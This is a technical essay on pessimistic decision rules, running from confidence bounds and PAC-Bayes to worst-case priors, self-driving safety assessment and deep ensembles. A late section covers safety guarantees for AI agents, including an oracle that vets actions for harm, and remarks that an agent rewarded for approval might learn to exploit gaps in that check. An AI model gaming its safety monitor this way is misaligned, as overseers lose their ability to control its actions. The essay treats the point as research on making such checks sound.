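| Hoeffding's inequality | Never adopts |
| Exact binomial bound | 20 |
| Posterior quantile, uniform prior | 20 |
| Posterior quantile, Beta(100, 1) prior | 4 |

All of these rules are admissible, including the last, which replaces a treatment that cures 80 percent of patients with one that failed 16 times out of 20. That rule does better than the others whenever the new treatment is superior, and admissibility does not depend on how plausible that is after 16 failures.

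The criterion rules out one proposal from the discussion of minimax regret. A decision-maker who minimises worst-case regret over a 95 percent interval, and who can treat part of a population, treats a fraction that rises gradually with x rather than jumping from none to everyone at a threshold. This rule treats half the population on average when μ = 0, so the rule that treats everyone when x is positive dominates it. When μ is one standard error, the fractional rule treats 73 percent of people on average and the threshold rule treats 84 percent.

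This result depends on judging rules by average value. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* shows that threshold rules are no longer sufficient under many criteria that penalise large regrets more than proportionally, so some fractional rules are not dominated. If a rule always treats everybody alike, however, its value in a given true state can take only two levels, so the probability of error determines the whole distribution of that value. Replacing the average with a quantile or another increasing criterion therefore cannot reverse dominance between two such rules. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* develops this comparison.

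### A valid bound that wastes data

A pessimistic rule can have exact 95 percent coverage and still be inadmissible. Suppose an analyst computes the lower confidence bound from only half of the observations. The standard error of the half-sample average is √2·s, so the option passes with probability

Φ( μ/(√2·s) − 1.645 ).

With all the data, the probability is

Φ( μ/s − 1.645 ).

The two probabilities are equal only at μ = 0, where both are 5 percent and the choice makes no difference to value.

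| True value, in standard errors of the full sample | Adopts, half the data | Adopts, all the data |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 17% | 26% |
| 2 | 41% | 64% |
| 3 | 68% | 91% |

The full-data rule adopts good options more often and bad ones less often, so it dominates the half-data rule. A posterior quantile computed from half the data is also dominated, because it ignores observations that would improve the decision. This comparison assumes a single option fixed in advance. Splitting the data can help in other settings, such as when analysts choose a promising policy on one half and test it on the other.

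Admissibility no longer excludes any rule when the data cannot reveal the sign of μ. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider a policymaker who has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries and must decide whether to adopt it at home. Suppose that, over some range of true effects abroad, the effect at home could be either positive or negative. To dominate the original rule, a rival must adopt at least as often over that range in case the effect at home is positive, and at most as often in case it is negative, so it must adopt exactly as often. With normal data, two rules that adopt equally often over such a range do so everywhere, so neither can dominate the other. Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that every rule is admissible in this setting, including tossing a coin and the half-data rule.

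### The prior implied by a confidence penalty

Among several options, the confidence-bound rule picks the option with the highest x_i − z·s_i, where z is 1.645 for a 95 percent bound. Which prior would make the posterior mean equal to this score?

Take a prior density for each value proportional to exp(−cμ), which favours low values more strongly as c rises. Multiplying it by the normal likelihood gives a density proportional to

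exp( −cμ − (x − μ)²/(2s²) ).

Completing the square shows that this is a normal distribution with standard deviation s and mean

x − c·s².

To match the penalty z·s, c must equal z/s. If each observation has noise with standard deviation σ, then s = σ/√n and c = z·√n/σ, so the implied prior changes with the sample size.

| Observations (σ = 1) | Standard error s | Penalty z·s | Implied c |
|---|---|---|---|
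| 4 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 16.5 |

The prior is most tilted against the option with the most data. A rise of 0.5 in value divides the prior density by about 5 for the option with four observations and by about 3,700 for the option with a hundred. The second option still gets the smaller penalty because its data outweigh the steeper prior. If c were the same for both options, the penalty would shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. At c = 3.3, it would be 0.82 for the first option and 0.03 for the second.

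### Why this troubles a Bayesian more than a frequentist

A plan to collect more observations does not usually give a Bayesian a reason to think worse of an option. Savage (1972) calls the likelihood principle a corollary of Bayes' theorem. Under this principle, data should affect a conclusion only through the likelihood. A larger sample changes the likelihood but gives no reason to start from a different prior. The exception is when the sample size itself carries information, as when doctors use a treatment often because it works. That would be a reason to think better of the well-sampled option, whereas the exponential prior favors low values most strongly for that option.

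The changing prior also leads to inconsistent decisions over time. Suppose the analyst starts with c = 3.3, which justifies the confidence penalty after four observations, and then collects 96 more. If the average of all 100 observations is 0.1, updating the original prior gives a posterior mean of 0.07, so the option beats a default worth 0. Under the confidence-bound rule, the option scores −0.06 and loses to the default. To agree with the rule, the analyst would have to replace the original prior with a much more pessimistic one when the new data arrived.

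A frequentist need not believe the prior. Manski (2019) explains in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that Wald's theory evaluates a rule as a procedure chosen before the data are seen. A study with four observations and a study with a hundred are different decision problems. The prior is used only to prove that no other rule dominates the chosen one in a given problem, and the theory does not require the same prior in both. A frequentist who is still uneasy about the penalty's size has to argue from regret or coverage.

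### What improper priors cannot prove

The prior exp(−cμ) is not enough to prove that the confidence-bound rule is admissible, because the prior is improper. Its integral is infinite, so it cannot be rescaled into a probability distribution. Averages over an improper prior can also be infinite, so the argument that a uniquely best rule is admissible does not apply.

Duanmu and Roy cite Charles Stein's discovery that limits of Bayes rules can be inadmissible, which matters in practice. In Stein's problem, a statistician estimates several normal means and tries to minimise the total squared error. The observed averages are the posterior means under a flat prior, but with three or more means, another estimator has a lower expected error whatever the true means are. When ten true means are all zero and each average has a standard error of 1, the observed averages have an expected total squared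 error of 10. An estimator that James and Stein later proposed, which shrinks all the averages towards zero by a common factor, has an expected error of 2.

However, Stein's result is about estimates, not choices. Multiplying every average by the same positive factor keeps them in the same order, so the same option still looks best.

For choices among any finite number of options with independent normal estimates and known standard errors, proper priors fill the gap. Give option i a normal prior with mean −κ·z·s_i and variance κ·s_i², independently of the others, where κ is any positive number. The posterior mean is then

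( κ/(1 + κ) )·( x_i − z·s_i ).

The factor in front is the same for every option, so the option with the highest lower confidence bound always has the highest posterior mean. Ties have probability zero, so choosing that option is the only optimal rule under this prior. The confidence-bound rule is therefore admissible with several options as well. As κ grows, the prior's shape over any fixed range of values approaches exp(−z·μ/s_i), the improper prior derived above.

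The same proof works for any z, including zero and negative values, so the greedy and optimistic rules are admissible too.

Posterior-quantile rules are also admissible. Suppose every option has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the decision-maker picks the option with the highest 5 percent posterior quantile. Lowering the prior means while keeping the standard deviation at 1 can make the posterior means equal to those quantiles. The required prior mean is −3.7 for an option with a standard error of 0.5, and −16.5 for one with a standard error of 0.1. A Bayesian who uses low quantiles therefore makes the same choices as an expected-value maximiser whose prior depends on the sample size, even though their stated prior is the same for every option. Someone who rejects expected utility will not object to this mismatch between the two priors.

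### Dominance and a better average

If one rule dominates another, its average value is at least as high over every prior. A higher average over one prior does not establish dominance, because the rule may still do worse for some true values. The table compares four rules for a single option whose value has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate from the full dataset has a standard error of 1.

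| Rule | Admissible | Average value over the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt if the posterior mean is positive | Yes | 0.28 |
| Adopt if the 95% confidence bound is positive | Yes | 0.14 |
| Adopt if the 95% bound from half the data is positive | No | 0.09 |
| Adopt if the 5% posterior quantile is positive | Yes | 0.07 |

The inadmissible half-data rule has a higher average value under this prior than the admissible posterior-quantile rule. The posterior-quantile rule does better when the option is bad, because it adopts bad options less often, but under this prior it loses more by refusing good ones. If these were the only two rules available, someone who trusts the prior and wants a high average should therefore prefer the half-data rule. If the full-data confidence bound is also available, nobody who judges by average value has a reason to use the half-data rule, whatever their prior.

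## Rules that use a prior and still guard against a wrong one

An admissible rule can still be based on a terrible prior, like the one that led to adopting a treatment after 16 failures in 20 trials. A decision-maker with some prior knowledge can use it and still limit this risk. Under some rules, a bad prior only makes the bounds wider. Other rules protect against only some errors in the prior.

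### Sharing out the error probability

When a decision-maker needs lower bounds for k options to hold together, the usual correction divides δ by k. The shares need not be equal. Give option i a weight P(i), with weights that sum to 1 and that the decision-maker fixes before seeing the data. The Hoeffding margin for option i is then

√( ln(1/(δ·P(i))) / (2n_i) ).

The bound for option i fails with probability at most δ·P(i), so the probability that any bound fails is at most δ, whatever the true values are.

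With ten options, 20 observations of each and δ = 0.05, equal weights give every option a margin of 0.36. Putting 91 percent of the weight on a favourite and 1 percent on each of the others gives a margin of 0.28 for the favourite and 0.44 for the rest. If the favourite is poor, the margins on the other nine are wider than necessary, but joint coverage is still at least 95 percent, whereas an overconfident prior can greatly reduce the coverage of a posterior quantile.

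PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this idea to infinitely many options. The analyst fixes a prior distribution P over policies, looks at the data, and then chooses any distribution Q, which can be a Bayesian posterior but doesn't have to be. The margin grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q/P) under Q. If Q puts all its weight on option i, the divergence equals ln(1/P(i)), the extra term in the margin above.

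### A PAC-Bayes bound for logged decisions

*PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees* (Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin, 2022) applies such bounds to a system that receives a context, such as a user's history, before it chooses an action. The policies are randomised. For each context, the system draws a set of parameters from Q and takes the action that scores highest under them.

The data come from an older policy, so the analyst estimates a new policy's value by importance sampling. Each weight is the new policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the old policy's. Very small old-policy probabilities would make this estimate erratic, so the analyst raises any below a floor c to c. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, this can only lower the estimate on average, which keeps a lower bound valid.

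Write V(Q) for the policy's value, V̂(Q) for the estimate, and K for KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). For rewards between 0 and 1, one of their bounds becomes

V(Q) ≥ max over λ > 0 of [ exp(c·λ·V̂(Q) − K/n) − 1 ] / [ c·(e^λ − 1) ].

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every Q at once, so the analyst can choose the Q with the highest bound and still trust the result. The table gives the bound for an estimated value of 0.6, with 10,000 records, c = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The last column uses a slightly improved version of an earlier bound by London and Sandler.

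| KL(Q‖P) | Lower bound on value | Earlier bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.38 | below 0 |
| 500 | 0.12 | below 0 |

If P and Q are normal with a standard deviation of 1 for each parameter, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres. A divergence of 50 means that the parameters have moved a total distance of 10 from the prior's centre. If the prior is centred in the wrong place, the parameters have to move farther, which lowers the bound.

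Sakhi and colleagues centre the prior on the old policy. Their rule deploys the new policy only if its lower bound exceeds the old policy's value, and otherwise keeps the old one running to collect more data. They tested it on four labelled datasets of images and video, counting an action as successful if it named a correct label. The earlier bound never guaranteed an improvement, the bound above did in most cases, and a variant that also accounts for the estimate's variance did in all of them. The bounds with the best guarantees also produced the policies that performed best on test data.

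The guarantee requires independent records, known probabilities for the old policy's actions and a prior that does not depend on the same data. Sakhi and colleagues set their prior using a separate 5 percent of the training data. The guarantee does not require a likelihood or a list of models that includes the true one. The bound applies to the average over Q, so an analyst who draws one set of parameters and uses it for every decision has no guarantee for that draw. Flynn, Reeb and colleagues (2022) surveyed this field in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* and found useful guarantees for offline problems, but loose bounds on total regret for the online algorithms they tested.

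### Tuning a posterior threshold

A decision-maker can also keep the posterior and change the posterior probability they require. Designers of Bayesian clinical trials often do this by simulation, raising the required probability until an ineffective treatment passes in no more than, say, 5 percent of simulated trials.

For one normal measurement the calculation is exact. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the prior for an option's value is normal with mean m and standard deviation 1, and the decision-maker adopts the option if the posterior probability of a positive value is at least c. This happens when the measurement x is at least √2·z − m, where z is the c quantile of a standard normal variable. A worthless option, with a true value of 0, then passes with probability

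Φ(m − √2·z).

| Prior mean | Worthless option passes, c = 95% | c needed for a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 87.8% |
| 1 | 9.2% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 37% | 99.5% |

Once tuned, all three rules adopt the option exactly when x exceeds 1.645, the same threshold as for the ordinary lower confidence bound, so the prior no longer affects the decision. With a single option and a fixed amount of data, no rule can hold the error rate at 5 percent and also gain from prior knowledge.

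With several options, the prior still matters because it affects how much of the allowed error each option gets. Suppose options A and B each have one measurement, their prior means are 0 and 1, and both must meet the same posterior threshold. Keeping the chance of adopting a worthless option at 5 percent requires a threshold of 97.1 percent. A then needs a measurement above 2.68 and B needs one above 1.68, whereas splitting the error equally would require 1.95 from each. If the prior is wrong and A's true value is 2, A passes 25 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent under the equal split. The wrong prior makes a good option harder to adopt, but the chance of adopting a worthless one stays within the 5 percent limit.

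A tuned threshold can be absurd as a statement of belief. Under the Beta(100, 1) prior from the example with 16 failures, keeping the error rate below 5 percent would mean requiring 20 successes in 20 trials. With 19 successes, the posterior probability that the new treatment is worse is about seven in a hundred billion, so the tuned threshold would have to be even lower than that.

For most practical designs, analysts have to estimate the error rate by simulation at selected parameter values, and the highest error rate may occur between those values. The error rate can also depend on nuisance parameters, such as the recovery rate of untreated patients. Where theory provides a matching prior, using it avoids the tuning, because the prior is chosen to give the intended error rate.

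### The worst case over a set of priors

Instead of correcting one prior, a decision-maker can name a set Γ of priors and prepare for the worst of them. In its value form, a Gamma-minimax rule maximises

min over π in Γ of E_π(value of the option chosen).

As Lim and Park explain, this becomes the ordinary Bayes rule when Γ contains one prior, and maximin when Γ contains every prior. Another version minimises the largest expected regret.

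After the data arrive, the decision-maker can update each prior separately and take the worst case over the posteriors. Suppose the prior for an option's value is normal with standard deviation 1 and a mean anywhere between −1 and 1. One measurement x with unit noise gives posterior means from (x − 1)/2 to (x + 1)/2. The value version adopts the option only if x exceeds 1, while the regret version adopts it if x exceeds 0. These rules are not always dynamically consistent, because the choice made after updating can differ from the choice made in advance.

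The set of priors has to leave some out, or the data will have no effect. If every hypothesis could have produced the observed data, updating the set of all priors gives back the set of all distributions over the hypotheses.

### Conservative Bayesian inference for a self-driving car

Conservative Bayesian inference uses this approach to judge whether software is safe enough. An assessor states only the probabilities they can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate meets a target, and considers every prior consistent with those probabilities. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes it as a special case of the Gamma-minimax approach applied after updating, with two actions, accepting and rejecting the software.

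Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask how many miles without a fatality would show that a self-driving car is at least as safe as human drivers. American drivers in 2013 caused p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ fatalities per mile. The developers aim for a rate ε that is one hundred times lower, and the assessor believes with probability θ that they have reached it. The model assumes that the probability of a fatality is the same for every mile and that miles are independent.

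For a record with no fatalities, the worst prior puts all its probability on two points. It puts θ at ε, the value within the target range that makes a clean record least likely, and 1 − θ just above p, the unacceptable value that makes a clean record most likely. For 95 percent posterior confidence in a rate of at most p, the odds have to reach 19 to 1. They start at θ/(1 − θ), and n clean miles multiply them by about exp(n(p − ε)), so

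n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε).

| Method | Clean miles required | Chance that a car with rate p passes |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 90% | 69 million | 47% |
| θ = 50% | 273 million | 5.1% |
| θ = 10% | 476 million | 0.6% |
| Classical 95% confidence | 275 million | 5.0% |

The conservative method needs fewer miles than the classical one when θ is above about 49 percent. However, it cannot support a claim of a rate better than ε, even with a very long clean record, because the assessor has not stated how the probability is spread below the target.

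The last column shows the limits of this protection. The method allows for any prior that agrees with θ, but it takes θ itself as given. At θ = 90 percent, a car no safer than a human driver has nearly an even chance of passing. If only half of such designs reach their target, the posterior confidence after 69 million clean miles could be as low as 68 percent instead of the stated 95. An assessor who wants protection against a wrong θ has to put a range on θ too, or use the confidence bound.

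### How a single fatality changes the worst prior

The worst prior depends on the data. Zhao and colleagues also consider a stricter claim, a fatality rate of at most 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile, again with θ = 90 percent. With no fatalities, the formula gives a requirement of 186 million miles. With one fatality, the requirement rises to 3.88 billion miles, about 16 times the classical figure of 243 million in their comparison.

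After a fatality, the most damaging assumption is that a car meeting the target would be almost perfectly safe, because a fatality then strongly suggests that this car does not meet it. The worst prior therefore moves the 90 percent probability from ε to the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, here 10⁻¹⁵. This lower limit did not matter for a clean record, but it now has a large effect on the required mileage. Raising it to 10⁻¹² would cut the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles.

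The worst prior also depends on the claim, so Zhao and colleagues warn against using a prior that is worst for one claim to assess another. Suppose the car in the table, with θ = 90 percent, has driven 690 million clean miles. Under the prior that is worst for the confidence claim, its expected fatality rate is 1.10 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. The highest expected rate under any permitted prior is 1.66 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 50 percent higher.

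No set of priors corrects a wrong sampling model. Salako and Muhammad report earlier work in which small departures from independence between failures significantly affected conservative results. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), they also find that analysts can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from logs that count failures without recording whether the software raised a false alarm or missed a danger, even when they try to use those logs cautiously.

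### The worst case over plausible world models

An assessor can choose a set of priors for a single failure rate, but an agent acting in a complicated environment needs models of how the world responds to its actions. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent with one prior over a countable list of such models. At each step, the agent collects the most probable models until their combined posterior probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy whose lowest value over these models is highest. A model can therefore affect the decision if it keeps enough posterior weight, even if it is far from the most probable.

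Because this agent avoids anything new, it can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human. It does so when the worst-case value of every policy is zero, and sometimes when the mentor would earn much more under models drawn from the agent's posterior. In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability of asking for help goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter don't prove a finite bound on how long either result takes.

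Their safety theorem concerns an event E that has never happened, such as a particular catastrophe. Let μ be the true model, and let μ_E be a copy of it in which all rewards are zero forever once E has happened. If w(μ_E) is the prior weight of this copy, then the probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E).

The proof relies on the fact that no observation can distinguish μ from μ_E until E happens, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays fixed until then. The true model's weight is also unlikely ever to shrink by a large factor, by the same martingale argument that supports Neiswanger and Ramdas's confidence band. With high probability, μ_E therefore keeps a weight above 1 − β, which guarantees that the agent considers it. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another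 action or asks the mentor.

The designers don't have to describe E, or even think of it, as long as the agent's models are rich enough to detect it. But β has to be extremely close to 1. If μ_E has a prior weight of one in a million, a 95 percent guarantee requires the agent to consider models covering all but 0.000005 percent of its posterior. With β = 0.95, the theorem guarantees nothing unless μ_E has a prior weight above 5 percent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. They offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind.

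### An upper bound on the probability of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use a similar set of models to decide whether a proposed action is safe enough. Rank the models by posterior weight. A model enters the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all models ranked above it. If the true model has prior weight P* and α is less than δ·P*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every proposed action,

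true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm that any model in the set predicts.

The data need not be independent. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues also prove that a simpler rule eventually works, which is to use the model with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. The theorem does not say how much data is enough, so a user cannot tell when the guarantee applies.

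Suppose four models started with equal weight and now have posterior weights of 60, 30, 8 and 2 percent. They give an action a 1, 3, 50 and 90 percent probability of causing harm, respectively, so the posterior average is 7.3 percent. With α = 0.1, the set contains only the first two models and the bound is 3 percent, but the guarantee holds with probability only 60 percent. Raising that probability to 95 percent requires α below 0.0125. The set then contains all four models, and the bound rises to 90 percent.

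Bengio and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations where an agent chose among ten options and any reward above a threshold caused an explosion. The agent started with equal belief in 1,024 possible reward patterns, so a 95 percent guarantee would need α below about 0.00005. The rule rejected almost every action when α was near 0, so the agent earned little, and it rejected few when α was near 1, so the agent often died. At intermediate values of α, the rule did about as well as one based on the posterior average. The bound was correct more often than the theorem requires. However, it was usually too low when α was large and an action's true probability of harm was 50 percent, so most of the correct bounds came from less dangerous actions.

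### When the true model has no prior weight

Both theorems assume that the true model is on the list with positive prior weight, and they guarantee nothing if it isn't. The simulation met this assumption because its designers drew the true pattern from the agent's own prior. Choosing β or α to meet a target requires knowing a lower limit on the true model's prior weight, but not the exact weight.

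With independent data, the posterior concentrates on the models closest to the truth in relative entropy, a measure of how well they predict the data. These models can underestimate harm. Suppose an action causes harm 20 percent of the time, but the list contains only two models, one predicting 10 percent and the other 50 percent, with equal prior weight. After 20 harmful outcomes in 100 trials, the odds favour the 10 percent model by about 2.8 million to 1. With α = 0.01, the 50 percent model drops out of the set and the bound settles at 10 percent, half the true rate. More data favour the 10 percent model even more strongly. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of 32 percent from the same 100 trials and needs no list of models.

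Cohen and Hutter's remedy is a list of models so long that it almost certainly includes the true one, such as every model that a computer program can approximate. Each model then gets little weight. If the prior halves a model's weight for every extra bit needed to describe it, a 100-bit model gets a weight of roughly 10⁻³⁰, and α has to be smaller still. With α that small, the set admits many strange models that happen to fit the data, and some of them will predict harm from harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues describe limiting this excess caution as an open problem.

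The guarantees also assume exact posterior weights, which nobody can calculate for a realistic list of models. Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the weights and to search for cautious models. Errors in these estimates could leave a dangerous possibility out of the set, and an agent rewarded for getting its actions approved might learn to find such gaps.

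## Ensembles used in place of a posterior

Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large neural network, so practitioners usually train several networks on the same task and treat their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. They often use the lowest of the networks' predictions in place of a low posterior quantile. Ordinary training does not produce random draws from the posterior, and even if it did, the lowest of five predictions would exceed the true value one time in six.

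### Training the members and reading off a bound

The usual method is the deep ensemble, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017. An analyst trains several networks with the same structure on the same data, starting each from different random weights. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification in machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) describes two variants. In a bootstrap ensemble, each member trains on a different subset of the data. The members of a multi-head ensemble share most of one network and differ only in their output layers.

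Three common pessimistic scores for an ensemble are the lowest prediction, a low quantile of the predictions, and their mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. Suppose five members predict 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.70 and 0.80 for an option. The lowest prediction is 0.50, and the second lowest, a rough quantile, is 0.60. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations is 0.47.

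An ensemble's training compute and storage grow in proportion to its number of members. According to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), ensembles commonly have five members, and adding more brings diminishing returns. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) describes holding more than a few members in memory as unrealistic for networks with billions of parameters.

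### How many members a 5 percent bound needs

In the ideal case, the K members of an ensemble are independent draws from the exact posterior. A Bayesian treats the true value as one more draw from the same distribution. Each of the K + 1 draws is equally likely to be the lowest, so the true value falls below all K members with probability 1/(K + 1). The lowest of five members is therefore a 17 percent bound on average, and a 5 percent bound requires 19 members.

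| Ideal members | Chance that the true value is below the minimum | Average minimum, in standard deviations below the mean (normal posterior) | Chance that the minimum is above the 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 0.56 | 90% |
| 5 | 17% | 1.16 | 77% |
| 10 | 9% | 1.54 | 60% |
| 19 | 5% | 1.84 | 38% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 2.31 | 5% |

The last column shows how much the result depends on chance. With 19 members, the error probability averages 5 percent over repeated trainings, but more than a third of such ensembles have a minimum above the true 5 percent quantile. An analyst who wants to be 95 percent sure that the minimum falls below that quantile needs 59 members.

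If the posterior is normal, a bound computed from the mean and standard deviation makes better use of a few members. The standard deviation has to be multiplied by more than 1.645, because it and the mean are both estimates. For five ideal members, Student's t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.34 for a 5 percent bound. A multiplier of 1.645 would give a 10 percent bound.

Choosing among several options makes a small ensemble less reliable. Unlike an exact posterior quantile, an ensemble's minimum contains random error from training, so the highest of several minimums is more likely to be too high than a single one. Suppose ten options have identical, independent posteriors and each has its own five ideal members. The true value of the option with the highest minimum is then below that minimum with probability 43 percent, compared with 17 percent for a single option. With 19 members for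 each option, the probabilities are 14 percent and 5 percent.

### When members are exact posterior draws

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a training procedure that produces ideal members for linear models with normal noise and a normal prior. Let the prediction for input x be x·θ, let the noise variance be σ², and let each parameter have prior variance λ. To train one member, the analyst adds fresh noise of variance σ² to every observed target y_i, giving ỹ_i, and draws a parameter vector θ̃ from the prior. The member is the θ that minimises

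Σ (ỹ_i − x_i·θ)² + (σ²/λ)·‖θ − θ̃‖².

Each repetition gives an independent draw from the exact posterior.

The ensemble needs both the added noise and the random prior draw to match the posterior. For one measurement x of a single value, with a prior mean of 0 and prior and noise variances of 1, the posterior has mean x/2 and standard deviation 0.71. A member trained by this procedure is (x + e + θ̃)/2, where e is the added noise and θ̃ is the random prior draw, and it has the same mean and standard deviation. If the analyst leaves out either e or θ̃, the standard deviation falls to 0.5. If the analyst leaves out both and varies only the starting point, every member converges to x/2 and the ensemble shows no uncertainty.

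For neural networks, Osband and colleagues give each ensemble member a second network, called a prior function, whose random weights stay fixed during training. The member's prediction is the sum of the two networks' outputs, and training adjusts the first network until the sum fits the perturbed data. The members agree where data are plentiful, and their different prior functions help keep their predictions different elsewhere. Without prior functions, an ensemble whose data contain only zero rewards may learn to predict zero everywhere, including in unvisited states. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that the members are no longer exact posterior draws when the networks are nonlinear.

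### What ordinary deep ensembles leave out

He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, identify what is missing when the networks are extremely wide. In the limit of infinite width, a network behaves during training as if it were linear in its parameters. A fixed function Θ, the neural tangent kernel, then describes how far a training step that changes the output at one input also changes it at another. If f₀ is the random function the network starts with, X the training inputs and Y the targets, training with squared error ends at

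f(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x,X)·Θ(X,X)⁻¹·(Y − f₀(X)).

This would be a draw from a Gaussian-process posterior if the starting functions had covariance Θ across members. Their covariance is only the last layer's contribution to Θ, so they lack the variance from all the earlier layers.

Suppose that, at an input uncorrelated with the training data, the earlier layers contribute as much variance as the last one. The members' standard deviation is then 71 percent of the posterior's, so subtracting 1.645 of the members' standard deviations gives a 12 percent quantile instead of the intended 5 percent one.

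The formula also implies that all members fit the training data exactly, so they agree at every training input. If an option has its own input and only two noisy rewards, every member will predict the average of those two rewards. The members would agree just as closely after 2,000 rewards. A pessimistic rule based on this ensemble would subtract no margin from either option's estimate and would repeat the greedy clinic's mistake.

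He and colleagues add the missing variance by adding a random, untrained function to each member. To allow for noise, they also perturb the targets. In the infinite-width limit with squared error, the members are then exact draws from the posterior under a prior with covariance Θ. He and colleagues prove that an ordinary ensemble is never less confident than this posterior. It is also never more confident than the posterior obtained by training only the last layer, so whether an ordinary ensemble is too confident depends on which prior the analyst accepts.

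In a test with 20 data points in two clusters, only the modified ensemble matched the spread of the exact posterior with covariance Θ. In handwritten digit recognition, the modification raised the error rate of a ten-member ensemble by about 0.2 percentage points. The analysis does not cover networks of ordinary width, whose kernel changes during training.

### Whether deep ensembles are Bayesian

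Some researchers treat ordinary ensemble members as posterior draws anyway. For example, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) calls them a Monte Carlo approximation of the posterior. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) repeats that the distribution of infinitely many infinitely wide members cannot be interpreted as a posterior without a modification.

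The best-known argument for calling ensembles Bayesian comes from Wilson and Izmailov (2020). *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* argues that the essence of the Bayesian approach is to average predictions over many plausible parameter settings. A network's posterior usually has many separate peaks. Standard approximations often describe only one of them, whereas separately trained networks tend to reach different ones, so their average can be closer to the true Bayesian average. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) adds that an accurate average does not require posterior samples or even a faithful approximation to the posterior.

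This defence does not carry over to low quantiles. Two values placed one standard deviation above and below the mean of a normal posterior reproduce its mean and variance exactly. The lower value is the 16 percent quantile, whereas the lower of two random draws falls, on average, at the 33 percent quantile. An ensemble of K members can therefore give the right average even if its minimum doesn't follow the 1/(K + 1) rule, and that minimum could be too high as easily as too low.

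*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) describes a deep ensemble as approximating the posterior with equal point masses at local peaks. This ignores the width of each peak and weights each peak by how often training finds it rather than by its posterior probability. Adding members corrects neither error. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) concludes that deep ensembles are not Bayesian in the classical sense, because they do not converge to the true posterior as they grow. But it notes that ensembles guaranteed to converge to the true posterior have not beaten ordinary ones in practice.

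*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) links ensembles to posteriors in another way, by fitting the prior to the data. The prior under which the observed data are most probable puts all its weight on the parameter settings that fit best. Updating this prior on the same data leaves it unchanged, so the posterior also puts all its weight on those settings, as an ensemble does. Because this prior does not describe anyone's belief before seeing the data, the guarantee of 95 percent average coverage no longer applies. For a pessimistic decision-maker, how often an ensemble's lower bound is too high matters more than whether the ensemble counts as a posterior.

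### Hundreds of networks for one robot

In offline reinforcement learning, the ensemble members are usually critics, networks that estimate the Q-value of each action. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) scores each action by the lowest estimate from N critics and leaves the rest of a standard algorithm almost unchanged. The paper tests this method on 18 logged datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. The standard algorithm, with two critics, averaged 16.2. With N tuned for each task, the average rose to 84.5, compared with 73.7 for CQL, the leading method at the time.

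The hopping robot task needed 200 to 500 critics on several datasets. If 500 critics were ideal, their minimum would be a 0.2 percent bound, about three standard deviations below the mean. Such extreme caution may have helped, but An and colleagues also found that the critics were too alike. When all the critics' value estimates slope the same way around a recorded action, they are also similar for nearby untried actions, so the minimum hardly penalises those actions.

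The second algorithm, EDAC, trains its critics to have different slopes. It needed fewer than 50 critics for the hopping robot, and its average score was 85.2. Because the training objective enlarges the disagreement among critics, their minimum is a tuned penalty and not an estimate of any particular posterior quantile. The networks were small enough that 500 critics took only about twice as long to train as two.

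### Shared and independent training targets

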